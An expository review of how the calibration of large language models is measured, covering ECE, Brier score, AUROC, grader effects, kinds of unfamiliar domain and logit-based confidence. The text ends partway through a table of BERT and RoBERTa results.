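# Calibration of large language models in unfamiliar domains: evidence on logit-based and self-reported probabilities

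## What calibration means and how it is measured

A large language model's wrong answers often read as fluently as its right ones, so users would like each answer to come with a confidence, a number from 0 to 1 that estimates the probability that the answer is correct. Calibration is how closely these confidences match the fraction of answers that are correct. If a model is calibrated, 70% of the answers it gives with a confidence of 0.7 are correct.

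Researchers measure a language model's confidence in two main ways. They can compute it from the probabilities the model produces as it generates text (a logit-based probability) or ask the model to state it as a number or phrase (a self-reported probability). Writers often cite surveys to support the claim that both are miscalibrated in unfamiliar domains, meaning, roughly, on material unlike the model's training data. Testing that claim takes some care because researchers use several measures of confidence, and one can fall sharply while another stays the same on the same answers.

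Developers publish little about calibration. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) reviews the public reports on nine models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. All nine reports include results on dozens of benchmarks, but none includes calibration results. OpenAI's earlier report on GPT-4 did include them. Most of the evidence comes from outside researchers, who choose their own measures.

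### How a language model produces text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits z into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

The exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the sum makes the results add up to 1. With three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Doubling the logits to 4, 2 and 0 would keep the candidates in the same order but raise the leading token's probability to 0.87.

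Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the next step with the phrase "So long and thanks for". In their example, a model gives probability 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to other tokens. The program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, which is called sampling, adds it to the text and starts again. Once "all" is added, "the" has a probability of 0.77. Models answer questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives a high probability to "Charles", and then to "Darwin". These probabilities describe which text comes next. Researchers have to test by experiment whether they can also serve as probabilities that an answer is true.

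Training happens in stages. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, so that it predicts the next token well across a huge collection of text. Fine-tuning trains it further on a smaller set of examples, typically instructions paired with good responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare the model's outputs, a second model is trained to predict their judgments, and the language model is then trained to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. A reasoning model is trained further, usually by reinforcement learning, to write out its working step by step before it answers.

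### Calibration error

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, gave a definition that work on language models has taken over. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every q between 0 and 1,

P(correct | confidence = q) = q

A model is calibrated if, among all the answers it gives with confidence q, the share that are correct is q. Out of 100 predictions at 0.8, about 80 should be right. Calibration is a property of groups of answers, so a single answer cannot confirm or refute it. A finite test cannot measure it exactly either, because a specific confidence such as 0.8137 may occur only once. Researchers therefore sort the answers into bins of similar confidence and compare average confidence with accuracy in each bin. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, and points below it indicate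 overconfidence.

Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to one number. With N answers in total, nₖ of them in bin k, and accₖ and confₖ for that bin's accuracy and average confidence,

ECE = Σₖ (nₖ / N) × |accₖ − confₖ|

Some papers report the root-mean-square calibration error (RMSCE) instead, which squares the gaps before averaging them:

RMSCE = √( Σₖ (nₖ / N) × (accₖ − confₖ)² )

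RMSCE squares the gaps, which gives more weight to large ones. Suppose 90% of a model's answers have no gap and the other 10% have a gap of 0.5. ECE is then 0.05 and RMSCE is 0.16, so figures for the two measures are not directly comparable.

Both depend on the bins. If a model gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence and 50 at 0.5, and 35 in each group are correct, separate bins each have a gap of 0.2, so ECE is 0.2. In one wide bin, average confidence and accuracy are both 0.7 and ECE is 0, because the overconfidence in one group cancels the underconfidence in the other. Very narrow bins exaggerate miscalibration, because a bin with only three answers shows a gap by chance alone.

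Researchers have not agreed on a remedy. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, use 20 bins of equal width for RMSCE. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) uses ten and adds an eleventh for confidence of exactly 1, since models often report complete certainty. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) puts equal numbers of answers in each bin, because with equal widths the low-confidence bins are nearly empty when a model does well. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) sets the number of bins from the data, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026) smooths over the bin edges in addition to reporting ordinary ECE. These choices alone may explain a small difference in ECE between two papers.

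ECE also depends on accuracy. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) points out that a method which gives uniformly high confidence can have a deceptively low ECE where accuracy is high. A model that assigns 0.95 to every answer has an ECE of 0.02 on questions where it is right 93% of the time and 0.55 where it is right 40% of the time. The lower figure results from easy questions and doesn't show that the model can tell when it is right.

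ECE also does not show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* therefore reports a signed gap as well, average confidence minus accuracy, which is positive for overconfidence. The signed gap can be near zero even when a model is poorly calibrated, because overconfidence on some answers offsets underconfidence on others.

### Scores that reward the true probability

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the average squared difference between the confidence pᵢ in each answer and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

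Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Lower is better. The score comes from weather forecasting, where Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, wanted a way of marking forecasts that would not tempt forecasters to write down something other than what they believed. (His version adds up the errors for "rain" and "no rain", so it runs from 0 to 2 and is twice the modern figure.)

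Statisticians call a score with this property strictly proper. As Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define it, a forecaster gets the best expected score by quoting her true belief, and only by doing so. For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Suppose an answer is correct with probability q and the model gives confidence p. The expected penalty is

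q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The last term does not depend on p, and the squared term is zero only when p = q. The squaring is essential because a penalty equal to the plain distance between confidence and outcome would reward exaggeration. An answer with a 0.7 chance of being right would then receive an average penalty of 0.42 at a confidence of 0.7, but only 0.30 at a confidence of 1.

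Pretraining minimises a score of the same family, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the token that actually came next. Guo and colleagues note that, in expectation, only the true distribution achieves the minimum. That gives some reason to expect good probabilities from a pretrained model on text like its training text, but no reason to expect them on other kinds of text. RLHF, which rewards outputs that people prefer, has no such property built in.

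The drawback of the Brier score is that it includes the term q(1 − q), which is largest when the model is right half the time. A perfectly calibrated model scores 0.09 on questions it answers with 0.9 confidence and 0.25 on questions it answers with 0.5, so a worse Brier score in medicine than in general knowledge may mean only that the medical questions were harder. Gneiting and Raftery point out that scores are directly comparable only when they refer to exactly the same set of cases, which scores from different domains never do.

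### Discrimination

Geng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Confidence Estimation and Calibration in Large Language Models*, distinguish absolute confidence, where the numbers themselves have to match reality, from relative confidence, where only their order counts. The quality of the order is discrimination, and the usual measure of it is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. Despite the name, it has a simple meaning. Draw one correct and one wrong answer at random; AUROC is the chance that the correct one has the higher confidence, with a tie counting as half:

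AUROC = P(c⁺ > c⁻) + ½ P(c⁺ = c⁻)

Here c⁺ is the confidence in the correct answer and c⁻ is the confidence in the wrong one. A value of 1 means that confidence perfectly separates correct answers from wrong ones, and 0.5 means it does no better than guessing.

AUROC depends only on how the confidence scores are ordered, so any rescaling that preserves the order leaves it unchanged. *Calibration-Constrained Diagnostics for Evaluating LLM Self-Evaluation* (2026) gives the extreme case of two predictors that are both right 65% of the time, where one always reports 65% confidence and the other always reports 99%. They have the same AUROC, but their calibration errors are 0 and 0.34.

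### A worked example

Suppose a model answers 100 familiar questions. It gives 50 answers at 0.9 confidence, of which 45 are correct, and 50 at 0.5, of which 25 are correct. Accuracy equals confidence in both groups, so ECE is 0.

The model then answers 100 unfamiliar questions, again with confidence 0.9 on 50 answers and 0.5 on the other 50. This time 25 of the first group and 5 of the second are correct. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 and 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4, so ECE is 0.40.

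AUROC is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer has the higher confidence, with ties counting half. The familiar set has 70 correct and 30 wrong answers, which makes 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has confidence 0.9 and the wrong one 0.5 in 45 × 25 = 1,125 pairs, and 45 × 5 + 25 × 25 = 850 pairs are ties. AUROC is therefore (1,125 + 425) / 2,100 = 0.738. The unfamiliar set has 30 correct and 70 wrong answers, which also makes 2,100 pairs. The correct answer has the higher confidence in 25 × 45 = 1,125 of them, and 25 × 25 + 5 × 45 = 850 are ties, so AUROC is again 0.738.

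The last column of the table replaces the model's confidence on the unfamiliar questions with a constant 0.3, its actual accuracy there.

| | Familiar | Unfamiliar | Unfamiliar, always 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Average confidence | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| RMSCE | 0 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Brier score | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| AUROC | 0.738 | 0.738 | 0.5 |

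So calibration can get much worse while the ranking stays just as good. How much this matters depends on the use. If a clinic acts on any answer above 0.8 and sends the rest to a doctor, one in ten of the answers it acts on would be wrong for familiar questions and one in two for unfamiliar ones. An editor with time to check half the answers is better off, since the 0.5 group is the right one to check in both cases, but that group contains 25 of the 30 errors on familiar questions and only 45 of the 70 on unfamiliar ones. Relabelling 0.9 as 0.5 and 0.5 as 0.1 would bring ECE back to 0 on the unfamiliar questions. This is the idea of post-hoc calibration, but somebody has to grade answers from the unfamiliar set to find the new labels.

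The pattern also occurs in real data. Brier found something similar in weather forecasts. When his forecasters put the chance of rain at 80% or more, it rained no more than half the time. He still saw a relationship between forecast and outcome, and thought that adjusting the scale would improve the forecasts. Among language models, *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) found high ECE together with strong discrimination in several model families.

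An AUROC of 0.738 is modest, however. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) puts typical values for factual questions between 0.70 and 0.85. In its simulation, a model with an AUROC of 0.71 can cut its error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding its least confident answers, but it loses 52% of its correct answers.

The table's last column shows the reverse failure. A constant confidence equal to average accuracy has an ECE of 0 and an AUROC of 0.5, so it is perfectly calibrated but cannot distinguish errors from correct answers. Matta and colleagues prove that its RMSCE is also 0, because all answers fall in one bin, where confidence equals accuracy. The constant also has a better Brier score than the model's own confidence (0.21 versus 0.33), because the penalty for being 0.4 too high outweighs the benefit of the model's ranking. Meteorologists call this kind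 of forecast climatology, in which the long-run frequency of rain is repeated every day.

Matta and colleagues also stress that calibration depends on both the model and the set of questions. Suppose a model assigns a probability of 0.7 to every answer, and is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions. Its ECE is 0 on an equal mixture of the two subjects but 0.2 on each subject alone. A model can therefore have a low ECE on a broad benchmark and still be seriously miscalibrated in a particular field the benchmark covers.

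### Who decides that an answer is correct

Each of these measures requires a confidence for every answer and a judgment of whether the answer is right. This judgment is trivial for multiple-choice questions, but free-text answers require a grading method. Under exact match, an answer counts as correct only if it is the same string as the reference. Overlap measures such as ROUGE-L compute how much wording the answer shares with the reference, and the answer counts as correct if the score is above some threshold. Increasingly, researchers use a second language model to grade the answers.

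Grading mistakes distort the measured calibration error. If exact match rejects a fifth of the correct answers to the familiar questions above because they are worded differently from the reference answer, the 45 correct answers at 0.9 become 36 and the 25 at 0.5 become 20. A perfectly calibrated model then has an ECE of 0.14 and looks overconfident, and its AUROC drops from 0.738 to 0.662. A lenient grader can hide some overconfidence. If it accepts a fifth of the wrong answers to the unfamiliar questions, ECE there falls from 0.40 to 0.26.

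Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in their survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, say that the choice of grading rule profoundly affects the conclusions of experiments. Ilia and Aziz (2026), in *A Tale of Two Error Categories*, measured how large this effect can be. They first reviewed 67 papers on the uncertainty of generated text. The most common graders were models used as judges (26 papers), followed by text overlap (19) and exact or near-exact match (14). Only six papers used human graders. Of the 61 papers with an automated grader, 14 had checked it against human judgments.

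They then had people grade short answers from four small open models to 300 factual questions, and compared the verdicts with those of automated graders. For Llama 3.1 8B on the trivia questions, exact match was a poor grader and the two judging models were good ones. ROUGE-L was good with a threshold of 0.1 but mediocre with 0.3, a setting few readers of a paper would check. The choice of grader had a large effect on AUROC. With human grading, that model's self-reported confidence had an AUROC of 0.92, the best of seven methods. The good automated graders lowered it by 0.11 on average and the mediocre ones by 0.22. Poor graders could also inflate the AUROC of a weak method. For Qwen2.5 7B, they raised that of the worst method by 0.29, from 0.67. Each combination of model and question set had only about 100 graded answers, so the individual figures are rough, but resampling the questions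 gave similar patterns.

A grader whose error rate differs between domains can distort comparisons of calibration. If correct answers in a specialist field have more synonyms or accepted spellings than those in a trivia quiz, exact-match grading will reject more of them, and the model will appear more overconfident in the specialist field even if its calibration is the same in both.

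## What makes a domain unfamiliar to a language model

The concept of an unfamiliar domain comes from older machine learning, where it had an exact meaning. Researchers trained a classifier, a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, on a dataset they knew completely, and treated that dataset as a sample from a probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels. New data are in distribution if they come from the same distribution and out of distribution if they come from a different one. The difference between the two distributions is called a distribution shift. A researcher who had both datasets could compare them to see what had changed.

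### Experiments with known training data

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) compared on a large scale how models' confidence behaves under distribution shift. They trained image classifiers on ordinary pictures and then distorted the test pictures in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five intensities each. For text, they trained a small network on newsgroup posts about ten of twenty topics and tested it on posts about the other ten. For a model that predicts clicks on online advertisements, they replaced a growing share of the input features with random values.

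A model can stay calibrated under such a shift if its confidence falls along with its accuracy, but in these experiments confidence did not fall far enough. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the shift grew, whichever method produced the confidence. Temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by a single number fitted on held-out examples, gave a low ECE on undistorted and slightly distorted pictures, but the ECE rose significantly with stronger distortion. On the advertising data, it gave a worse Brier score under shift than no correction. Averaging the predictions of several separately trained networks generally performed best under shift, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

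Ovadia and colleagues also tested inputs that belong to none of the categories, such as pictures of letters shown to a network trained only on digits. No answer could be right, so they checked only whether confidence fell, and with most methods it stayed high. Unfamiliar questions for a language model are usually more like the distorted pictures, because they have a right answer that the model can in principle produce.

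### Why the definition fits language models badly

Pretraining data are so large and varied that they leave out few subjects entirely. *Dolma* (2024), an open collection built for the OLMo models, contains three trillion tokens of English web pages, scientific papers, code, books, social media and encyclopedias. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) describes the boundary between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data as blurry for models trained at this scale. To be sure of using material a model had never seen, *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) began with a toy experiment, training a model from scratch on simple GPT-4-written stories with almost no spelling mistakes and then adding typos to the test stories.

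For most models, outsiders cannot inspect the training data. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found that they tended to do poorly on those about training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta were in the bottom half overall, although anyone can download their models. The European Union's AI Act requires developers to publish a summary of their training data, but *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had not done so as of March 2026. In August 2026 the EU's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had published no detailed summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Even a good summary would reveal little about whether the training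 data covered a particular disease or village.

### Four meanings of "unfamiliar"

Researchers therefore use "out of distribution" and "unfamiliar" for several different situations.

A domain may be unfamiliar to a model because its material is rare in the pretraining data or absent from it. Badhe, Shah and Kathrotia (2026) explain in *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* that each training step adjusts the model towards the text it has just processed, so the expected adjustment for a fact is proportional to how often the fact occurs. For a rare fact, the model can often do better in training by predicting a generic continuation than by predicting the true one. In their example, a model predicts that someone born in eighteenth-century France was a peasant because that is statistically likely. The model can assign such an answer a high probability even when it is wrong about that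 person.

The material may instead differ from the data used to fit a confidence estimator, which is any rule or small model that turns a language model's outputs into a confidence. Suppose an engineer fits temperature scaling on graded trivia answers and then uses it on legal questions. The classical definition works here because the engineer can compare the trivia answers with the legal ones. The legal questions are out of distribution for the temperature scaling, even though the language model's pretraining data may include a great deal of law.

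Events after the training cutoff, the date at which a model's training data end, are unfamiliar in another sense. For an election held after that date, the training data may include thousands of pages about the candidates but cannot include the result.

Finally, some researchers test calibration on questions that are much harder than usual, such as the expert-written questions in Humanity's Last Exam. A hard geometry problem may use only textbook concepts but combine them in a way that few people can work out.

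The remedies also differ. Giving the model documents can supply a rare or recent fact, and grading some legal answers lets the engineer refit the correction, but neither helps much with the geometry problem.

### What researchers measure instead

Researchers rarely know what a model was trained on, so they use proxies for how rare a topic is in its training data. The most common is the popularity of the entity (the person, place or thing) that a question is about. When the training data are open, researchers can count how often the entity appears. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026) indexes the complete training data of two OLMo models and counts how often each entity occurs under any of its known names. It groups the 200 least frequent entities of each type as sparse and the 200 most frequent as popular.

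Such counts are less certain for other models. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) uses frequencies from Dolma to study Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B as well, but nobody outside their developers knows how much their training data overlaps with Dolma.

An entity's frequency can also differ from the frequency of the name used in the question. Most texts about Lenin call him Lenin, so a question about Vladimir Ulyanov concerns a common entity under a less common name. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) counts the two separately. Its analysis leaves out names with a count of zero, because the software may have failed to link a mention to the right entity. It is therefore difficult to establish that something never appeared in a model's training data, even when that data is open.

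Researchers also use language as a proxy for unfamiliarity. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, reports that language models handle mild shifts but can get abruptly worse when the language changes or the text uses highly specialised jargon. This finding concerns performance, and calibration may not follow the same pattern. To measure recency, researchers compare an event's date with the model's training cutoff. To test confidence estimators, they fit them on one benchmark and evaluate them on another, which shows whether a correction transfers but not what was in the model's pretraining data.

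A fact can be familiar by one of these measures and unfamiliar by another. Badhe and colleagues separate facts that emerged after the cutoff, which they call the "New Tail", from older facts that few web pages mention, the "Forgotten Past". A flood in a remote district in 1890 happened long before any model's cutoff, so it counts as familiar by date but unfamiliar by frequency. A famous politician's resignation a week after the cutoff cannot be in the training data, but it counts as familiar by frequency because the politician's name is among the most common there. Sorting questions by popularity alone would therefore put the resignation among the easy ones.

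### Three ways calibration can fail

Calibration can fail in different ways, whatever makes the questions unfamiliar. In the earlier worked example, a model gave half its answers with 0.9 confidence and half with 0.5, and its accuracy fell from 70% on familiar questions to 30% on unfamiliar ones.

Accuracy may fall while confidence stays the same, as happened there. This could happen if the model's confidence depended mostly on something the two sets share, such as question format.

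Another possibility is that the model gets more questions it cannot answer, while the distribution of its confidence stays the same among correct answers and among wrong ones. Statisticians call this label shift. On the familiar questions, 45 of the 70 correct answers and 5 of the 30 wrong answers had a confidence of 0.9, so 90% of the answers at that confidence were right. If the same fractions hold for 30 correct and 70 wrong answers, about 19 correct and 12 wrong answers have a confidence of 0.9, and only 62% of the answers at that confidence are right.

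A formula gives the same result for any confidence. It uses odds, the probability that an answer is correct divided by the probability that it is wrong, so that a probability of 0.9 corresponds to odds of 9. By Bayes' rule, for answers with confidence c,

P(correct | c) / P(wrong | c) = [P(c | correct) / P(c | wrong)] × [P(correct) / P(wrong)]

Under label shift the first factor on the right does not change. The second goes from 7/3 to 3/7, so the odds for every answer change by the same ratio:

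r = (3/7) / (7/3) = 9/49 ≈ 0.18

An answer with a probability of 0.9 has old odds of 9 and new odds of 9 × 9/49 = 1.65, so its new probability is 1.65/2.65 = 0.62. An answer with a probability of 0.5 has old odds of 1 and new odds of 0.18, so its new probability is 0.16. The correction requires only the old accuracy and an estimate of the new one.

In the worst case, the relationship between confidence and correctness itself changes. Suppose the new domain is full of popular misconceptions, which the model repeats with high confidence. Only 5 of the 50 answers at 0.9 are correct, while 25 of the 50 at 0.5 still are. Accuracy is again 30%, so the formula again turns 0.9 into 0.62 and 0.5 into 0.16, although the actual fractions correct are 0.10 and 0.50.

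| | Familiar | Confidence stays | Label shift | Link changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 70% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Correct among answers at 0.9 | 90% | 50% | 62% | 10% |
| Correct among answers at 0.5 | 50% | 10% | 16% | 50% |
| AUROC | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.26 |
| ECE | 0 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| ECE after the odds correction | – | 0.09 | 0 | 0.43 |

The correction is exact under label shift, helps considerably when confidence stays the same, and does slight harm when the link changes. No formula that uses only the stated confidence and the overall accuracy can be right in all three cases. Accuracy is the same in the last three columns, so such a formula must give an answer at 0.9 the same corrected value in each, but the right values are 0.50, 0.62 and 0.10. Telling these cases apart requires grading answers from the new domain at each level of confidence.

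Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested the odds correction on real data. The confidence came from a separate program that watches AI agents repair software and predicts early whether a run will succeed or fail. Cao trained the program on runs from nine models and applied it to a tenth, holding out each of the ten models in turn. For predictions of failure, average confidence was 0.106 above the actual frequency, and the correction reduced this gap to 0.042. For predictions of success, the gap was already small and fell only from 0.019 to 0.017. Three gaps for individual models stayed above 0.10, the largest being 0.14 for predicted successes of GPT-5 mini. These figures overstate how well the correction would work in practice, because Cao used the held-out model's true success rate, which a user would have to estimate.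 Label shift thus explained only part of the miscalibration, at least for this program.

### Missing knowledge and ambiguous questions

A model can also be uncertain for reasons unrelated to the domain. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty is inherent in the task. Liu and colleagues' example is the question "What is the capital of this country?", which even a perfect model could not answer without knowing which country is meant. They associate unfamiliar topics with high epistemic uncertainty, which often appears as confident false statements.

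Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, find this division too coarse for language. Uncertainty from an ambiguous question is reducible, since the model can ask what the user meant, and a question with several right answers involves no noise. They tested the effect of each source of uncertainty by writing 539 questions in three versions. The first has a single correct answer, so only missing knowledge should make a model uncertain. The second accepts any of several answers, as in "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third leaves out needed information, so only a request for clarification counts as correct.

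Researchers applied 16 confidence and uncertainty measures to five models, including GPT-4.1 and Llama 3.3 70B, and scored how well each measure ranked good answers above bad ones. The score, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one, reflects discrimination, not calibration. Every measure did best on questions with a single answer, where self-reported confidence scored 0.61 on average and the logit-based probability of the whole answer scored 0.58. On questions with several right answers, the two scores fell to 0.26 and 0.42. When they mixed ambiguous questions with single-answer ones, the scores were 0.42 and 0.44.

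A model looks less certain than it should when a question has several right answers. If it knows four equally good answers, it may give each a probability of 0.25. That is a sensible estimate of how likely each answer is to come next in the text, but it understates the chance that each is correct, because all four are. Ambiguous questions make a model look more certain than it should. The models almost never asked for clarification and instead answered one reading of the question, and measured uncertainty was lower for these answers than for ordinary wrong ones.

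Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On single-answer questions, self-reported confidence scored 0.86 for GPT-4.1 but only 0.43 for Llama 3.1 8B. Goloburda and colleagues did not test reasoning models, which might more often detect that a question lacks information.

Their results make it harder to compare domains. A set of medical questions may be ambiguous more often than a set of trivia questions, because the medical questions allow several acceptable treatments or omit details about the patient. Confidence may then be less reliable on the medical questions even if the model knows both subjects equally well, and further training on medical texts would not fix that.

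## Probabilities read from a model's logits

A language model computes a probability for every token it writes, so deriving a confidence from these probabilities takes almost no extra computation. But they are probabilities of tokens, and a user wants the probability that the answer is right. Researchers have several ways of estimating this from the token probabilities, which can give very different figures for the same answer.

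### From tokens to an answer

Let an answer to question x consist of the tokens a₁ to aₙ. The probability that the model writes exactly this answer is the product of the token probabilities, each computed from the question and the tokens before it:

P(a | x) = P(a₁ | x) × P(a₂ | x, a₁) × … × P(aₙ | x, a₁, …, aₙ₋₁)

Four tokens at 0.9 each give 0.9⁴ = 0.66. Twenty such tokens give 0.12, so a long answer looks doubtful simply because it is long. The usual remedy is length normalization, which takes the nth root and so yields the geometric mean of the token probabilities pᵢ:

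P(a | x)^(1/n) = exp( (1/n) × Σᵢ ln pᵢ )

Both answers now score 0.9, but the normalized score is no longer the probability of any event. For example, two contradictory four-token answers with a probability of 0.5 each would both score 0.84, the fourth root of 0.5, but they cannot each be right 84% of the time.

Instead of the geometric mean, some researchers use the ordinary average of the token probabilities, which is less affected by a single unlikely token. Three tokens with probability 0.99 and one with probability 0.2 have an ordinary average of 0.79 and a geometric mean of 0.66. If the unlikely token is the year in a sentence about a battle, both figures probably overstate the chance that the sentence is correct.

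Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the alternatives:

H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

Entropy is 0 when one alternative has all the probability, and largest when all are equally likely. It can rank answers by certainty, but it is not a probability and must be converted into one before anyone can check its calibration. The alternatives may be single tokens or whole answers. Whole answers are too numerous to list, so Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in the Anthropic study *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, estimated their entropy from 200 sampled answers per question. On trivia, entropy was lower for the questions the model got right. On programming problems, it became a worse guide to correctness as models grew, because the larger models often wrote many different correct solutions.

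Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of length. The prompt lists the options with letters, the answer is a single letter, and the confidence is that letter's share of the probability on all the letters:

conf(A) = p(A) / [p(A) + p(B) + p(C) + p(D)]

If a model assigns a probability of 0.60 to answer A, 0.20 to the other answer letters combined, and 0.20 to unrelated tokens, its confidence in A after excluding the unrelated tokens is 0.60 / 0.80 = 0.75. This confidence is relative to the other listed options, and one of the listed options is normally right. When Kadavath and colleagues replaced the last option with "none of the above", accuracy and calibration both got much worse.

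For answers in free text, they introduced P(True). The model first writes an answer. A second prompt then shows the question with that answer and asks whether it is true or false, and the confidence is

P(True) = p("True") / [p("True") + p("False")]

This turns any answer into a two-way choice, however long it is, at the price of a second pass through the model.

### One answer in several wordings

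Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, a study from Apple, give the example of a model that may answer a question about the capital of France with "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Suppose these three wordings have probabilities of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.10, and "Lyon" has the other 0.15. The likeliest wording has a probability of only 0.45, but the meaning they share has

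0.45 + 0.30 + 0.10 = 0.85

Suppose a model gives 85% probability to an answer's meaning, summed over all the ways of wording it, but only 45% to the most likely wording. If the model is right on 85% of such questions, the probability of the meaning is calibrated and the probability of the most likely wording is 40 points too low.

Semantic entropy, which Nakkiran and colleagues credit to Farquhar and colleagues (2024), adds up the probabilities of wordings that share a meaning, then applies the entropy formula to the meanings. Entropy falls from 1.24 over the four wordings above to 0.42 over the two meanings, because a choice between "Paris" and "It's Paris" no longer counts as uncertainty.

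In practice, researchers sample several answers and use a second program to group them. Nakkiran and colleagues drew 50 answers to each question and, for most question types, used another language model to reduce each to a short standard answer and merge those that matched. The confidence is the share of answers in the largest group. Other researchers list the possible meanings in advance, but the model may put probability on answers outside the list, which *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* (2026) calls unexpressed mass. If the two listed meanings have probabilities of 0.30 and 0.10, rescaling them to sum to 1 raises the first to 0.75, even though the model put 0.60 on answers outside the list.

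### Why next-token training can produce calibration

Nakkiran and colleagues also offer an explanation of why a model trained only to predict text might give calibrated probabilities for meanings. Suppose it puts 0.7 on its favourite answer to certain questions, and that answer is right 60% of the time. With two possible answers, the average training penalty is

−(0.6 × ln 0.7 + 0.4 × ln 0.3) = 0.696

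Lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Training is designed to reduce this penalty, so it should remove a miscalibration that is easy to correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated on a set of questions if and only if no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty on those questions.

The rest of the argument is partly conjecture. To make the adjustment, the model must raise or lower the probability of a "Paris" answer from the first token on, so it needs some internal estimate of how likely it is to give that answer. This should be easy for a trivia question and hard for a problem that takes a page of working. The theory therefore predicts that base models, which have only been pretrained, will be calibrated when they answer directly. It doesn't predict calibration after reinforcement learning, which optimizes a different objective,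 or when a model reasons before it answers.

More than 650 experiments largely supported this, using models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and four sets of trivia and mathematics questions. Nearly all base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were well calibrated, including the small ones. This held even on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Among these models, calibration error did not correlate with accuracy.

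The theory predicts calibration on a test set only if there is no easy way left to reduce the model's penalty on that set, whereas pretraining reduces the penalty over the whole collection of text. Nakkiran and colleagues consider this assumption plausible where similar material makes up a reasonable share of the pretraining data. A disease with a few hundred pages among trillions of tokens hardly affects the total penalty, so the theory gives no reason to expect calibration on questions about it. The theory doesn't predict miscalibration either, since what the model learned from other questions may carry over.

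Even a perfect predictor of text may be wrong about the world. If 70% of the texts that answer a question repeat the same misconception, the predictor will assign that false answer a probability of 0.7. Kadavath and colleagues concede that their analysis does not separate "the truth" from "what humans say". *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) also points out that no stage of ordinary training requires the probability of an answer to equal how often it is right.

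### BERT and RoBERTa on new data

In *Calibration of Pre-trained Transformers*, Desai and Durrett (2020) fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, two pretrained models with 110 million parameters each, as classifiers on three tasks: judging whether one sentence follows from another, spotting paraphrases, and choosing the most plausible continuation of a sentence. They tested the models on held-out examples from the fine-tuning dataset and on a different dataset for the same task, which is what "out of domain" means here. For paraphrases, they fine-tuned the models on questions from Quora and tested them out of domain on Twitter posts.

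| Task and datasets | Model | Accuracy, in → out of domain | ECE, in → out of domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference, SNLI → MNLI | BERT | 90% → 74% | 0.025 → 0.070 |
| | RoBERTa | 91% → 79% | 0.019 → 0.036 |
| Paraphrase, Quora → Twitter | BERT | 90% → 88% | 0.027 → 0.085 |
| | RoBERTa | 91% → 87% | 0.023 → 0.096 |
| Continuation, SWAG → HellaSwag | BERT | 79% → 34% | 0.025 → 0.126 |
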